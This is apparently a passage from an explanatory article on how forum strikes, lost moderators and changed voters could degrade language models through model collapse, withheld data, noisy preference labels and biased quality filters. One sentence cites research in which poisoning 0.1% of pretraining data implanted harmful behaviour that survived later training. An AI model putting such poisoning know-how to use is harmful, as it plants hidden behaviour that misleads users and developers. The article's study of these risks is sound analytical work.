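The Stack Exchange strike raised a different worry, that AI-written answers would stay up and later models would learn from them. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeatedly training language models on their own output can cause "model collapse", in which the text they produce becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original training data.

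*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2. At least one number is missing from about 73% of ten-roll samples. Language models lose rare words and facts in a similar way. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks stable. A model trained on a baking forum might lose the one good answer about an obsolete oven long before it loses the advice on sourdough.

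Fresh human text should slow this down. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), researchers set up chains of seven generations of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), in which AI-written text made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each generation's training text. Their theory, which borrows from models of infectious disease, predicts that the damage nearly levels off when some of the text is human-written and keeps growing when none of it is. It also predicts less damage when the text comes from several sources. The researchers leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

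The earlier estimates for moderated sites, from 2.5% to about 5%, are well below the shares in that experiment. For the web as a whole, *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi, 2025) cites estimates that AI wrote 30–40% of active web text and that 74.2% of new pages contain some AI-written material. The second figure could include pages with a single AI-written paragraph, and all such estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes. If the contrast between moderated sites and the wider web is even roughly right, moderators are protecting an increasingly scarce supply of human writing, and their departure would matter more now than it did in 2019.

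### Simulated data strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated how much contributors could harm a film recommender by deliberately withholding data. They used one million ratings from 6,040 people, then a dataset with 20 times as many ratings. Strikers deleted all their past ratings but kept using the service, so they saw films ranked by average rating instead of by their own taste.

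The researchers measured quality using each user's held-out ratings. If a user had liked 12 of the held-out films, the researchers counted how many of those 12 appeared in the recommender's top 12. The smaller recommender found 77.4% of the liked films with everyone's data and about 76.0% without any personalisation, so personal data added only about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers cite evidence from Netflix that such margins can be worth a great deal of money.

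| When a random 30% of users strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by people who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the smaller dataset, a strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's quality to that of a method from 1999. On the larger one, 77% of users had to strike to reduce quality for the remaining users as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller one. This is probably because a large dataset contains many people with similar tastes, which makes some of their data redundant.

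A language model's loss would probably be smaller than the one in the first row. The strikers accounted for most of that loss, since they made up 30% of users and gave up all their personalisation. A chatbot does not need someone's old forum posts to answer that person's questions, so the second row is the better comparison. The simulated strikers also erased their history, whereas copies of old Reddit and Stack Exchange posts survive. A language model also learns from many sites, rather than depending on one company's ratings as a recommender does.

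Another of the simulations may apply better to forums. When half of the horror fans went on strike, accuracy fell about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else. Strikes by half of the women or half of the under-18s also reduced accuracy most for similar users, though a strike by half of the men affected everyone about equally. If the experts on one subject left a forum, the harm might likewise fall mainly on people who ask a model about that subject.

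#### Redirecting and altering data

A later paper, *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), covers more than strikes, describing how the public can reduce, stop, redirect or otherwise manipulate the data that companies rely on. The disputes described earlier include examples of each.

In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht proposed that unhappy users give their data to a competitor. This works best when the data are private. A programmer who moves from Stack Overflow to another public site helps any AI developer that copies the new site's data, including one the programmer wanted to punish.

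Affecting a model by altering data may take far fewer people than by withholding it. Xing and colleagues cite research in which manipulating 0.1% of the pretraining data implanted harmful behaviour that survived later training. But that was a coordinated attack with a specific target, and people who leave a site in anger rarely agree on what a model should learn.

### How many preference labels have to change

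Preference training tolerates a surprising number of random mistakes. If a proportion *p* of raters prefer the better of two answers, and chance then flips a proportion ε of the labels, the share of labels favouring the better answer is

*q* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.8, the Bradley-Terry model described earlier gives these results:

| Labels flipped at random | Labels favouring the better answer | Best-fitting score gap |
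|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

The better answer still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but its margin shrinks as more are flipped, so a model trained on limited data becomes more likely to rank the answers in the wrong order.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), working at Google, measured how wrong preference labels affect a trained model. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, flipped between 5% and 50% of them, and trained a model with 770 million parameters on the result. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

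When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but it did harm with 50% wrong. Flipping labels at random did about as much damage as flipping mostly the close calls.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports a gentler decline. With a standard training method, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. The experiments used different models and data, so the size of the decline evidently depends on the set-up. Both suggest that a few extra percentage points of random label error would be hard to notice.

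The worked example with veterans and other voters can be placed on this scale if the careful answer counts as the correct winner. With 21 votes per pair, the share of wrong labels would rise from about 17% to 20% if 10% of the veterans left, which should make little difference. If 45% left, it would rise to 35%, where the losses in Gao and colleagues' experiments were starting to steepen.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a complete reversal in one part. Suppose 2% of a developer's pairs concern home canning, and new voters push the share of wrong labels there from 20% to 80%. The overall error rate rises by only 1.2 points, and a general test would probably show no change, but the model would now favour the unsafe recipe. A change of raters is more dangerous than noise because its errors are in the same direction and on the same kind of question.

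SHP and WorldPM provide conflicting evidence on whether preferences learned from one subject carry over to another, so it is unclear how far such a reversal would spread.

### What dilutes the effect

Mixing community text with other data is probably the strongest protection. Longpre and colleagues list the reported training data of 17 language models, and the share of forum, social media and conversation text ranges from none to 50%. It was 2% for Meta's LLaMA and 50% for Google's PaLM. If a tenth of that text was written after a dispute and a fifth of the newer text got worse, the worsened part would be 0.04% of LLaMA's corpus and 1% of PaLM's. Xing and colleagues saw almost no effect from a 20% share of junk data, though in a different kind of training.

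Old copies help too, though they become outdated and developers may choose to exclude them. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model whose developers applied websites' current crawler rules to text from earlier years. If a forum's owner blocked AI crawlers after a dispute, a developer following that policy would also discard everything the forum's members wrote before the dispute.

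Quality filters catch nonsense better than errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless generated pages. When the researchers rebuilt the filtering steps behind the FineWeb corpus, only 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed. They also found one maze page in the released corpus. But the filters they tested did not separate defective text from sound text of the same kind. The researchers recommend checking whether content is correct or where it came from, which is close to what a forum's expert members do.

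Developers can also pay people to compare answers instead of relying on forum votes, but these comparisons are noisy too. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences differed from the reference judgements.

AI-written labels have mixed effects. Afzali and colleagues found that training on only the 30% of labels their small labelling model was most confident about worked better than training on human labels for the full set of pairs. Dropping doubtful labels is a good defence against random mistakes, but it would be a poor one against a change of raters, because a labelling model trained on the new raters' choices could repeat their errors with high confidence.

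### Where the effect could concentrate

Specialist knowledge is the most easily lost, because fewer other pages repeat what the experts wrote. Removing news sites made no measurable difference to Fan and colleagues' models, but removing medical pages did. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling, then continued its training with or without medical pages from sites that restricted it. Adding those pages raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The pages gave no consistent benefit when the first stage of training was much shorter. The gains are small, but no other type of restricted text produced comparable ones.

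Recent subjects are also vulnerable, because copies of a site made before a dispute don't cover software released during or after it.

Sites' restrictions on AI crawlers could make both problems worse. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of three training corpora, which found restrictive crawler rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text but on only 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys these rules has fewer good sources to compensate for a forum that has deteriorated.

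A filter trained on one community's data could spread a change in that community much further than the community's own text would. When Longpre and colleagues used a classifier to filter web pages, discarding the 9% it rated worst improved the model's performance on questions by 2.5% on average, while discarding the 27% it rated best lowered performance by 3.1%. The classifier tended to give academic and biomedical writing low ratings, although performance on questions in those fields improved the most with mild filtering.

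A developer who retrained such a classifier on a forum's newest top-voted answers would select pages from the whole web according to the remaining voters' taste. Adding more web pages would not help, because the same classifier would have chosen them. Keeping the old examples would avoid the problem. The developer could also detect it before training a model by comparing the pages that the old and new classifiers select.
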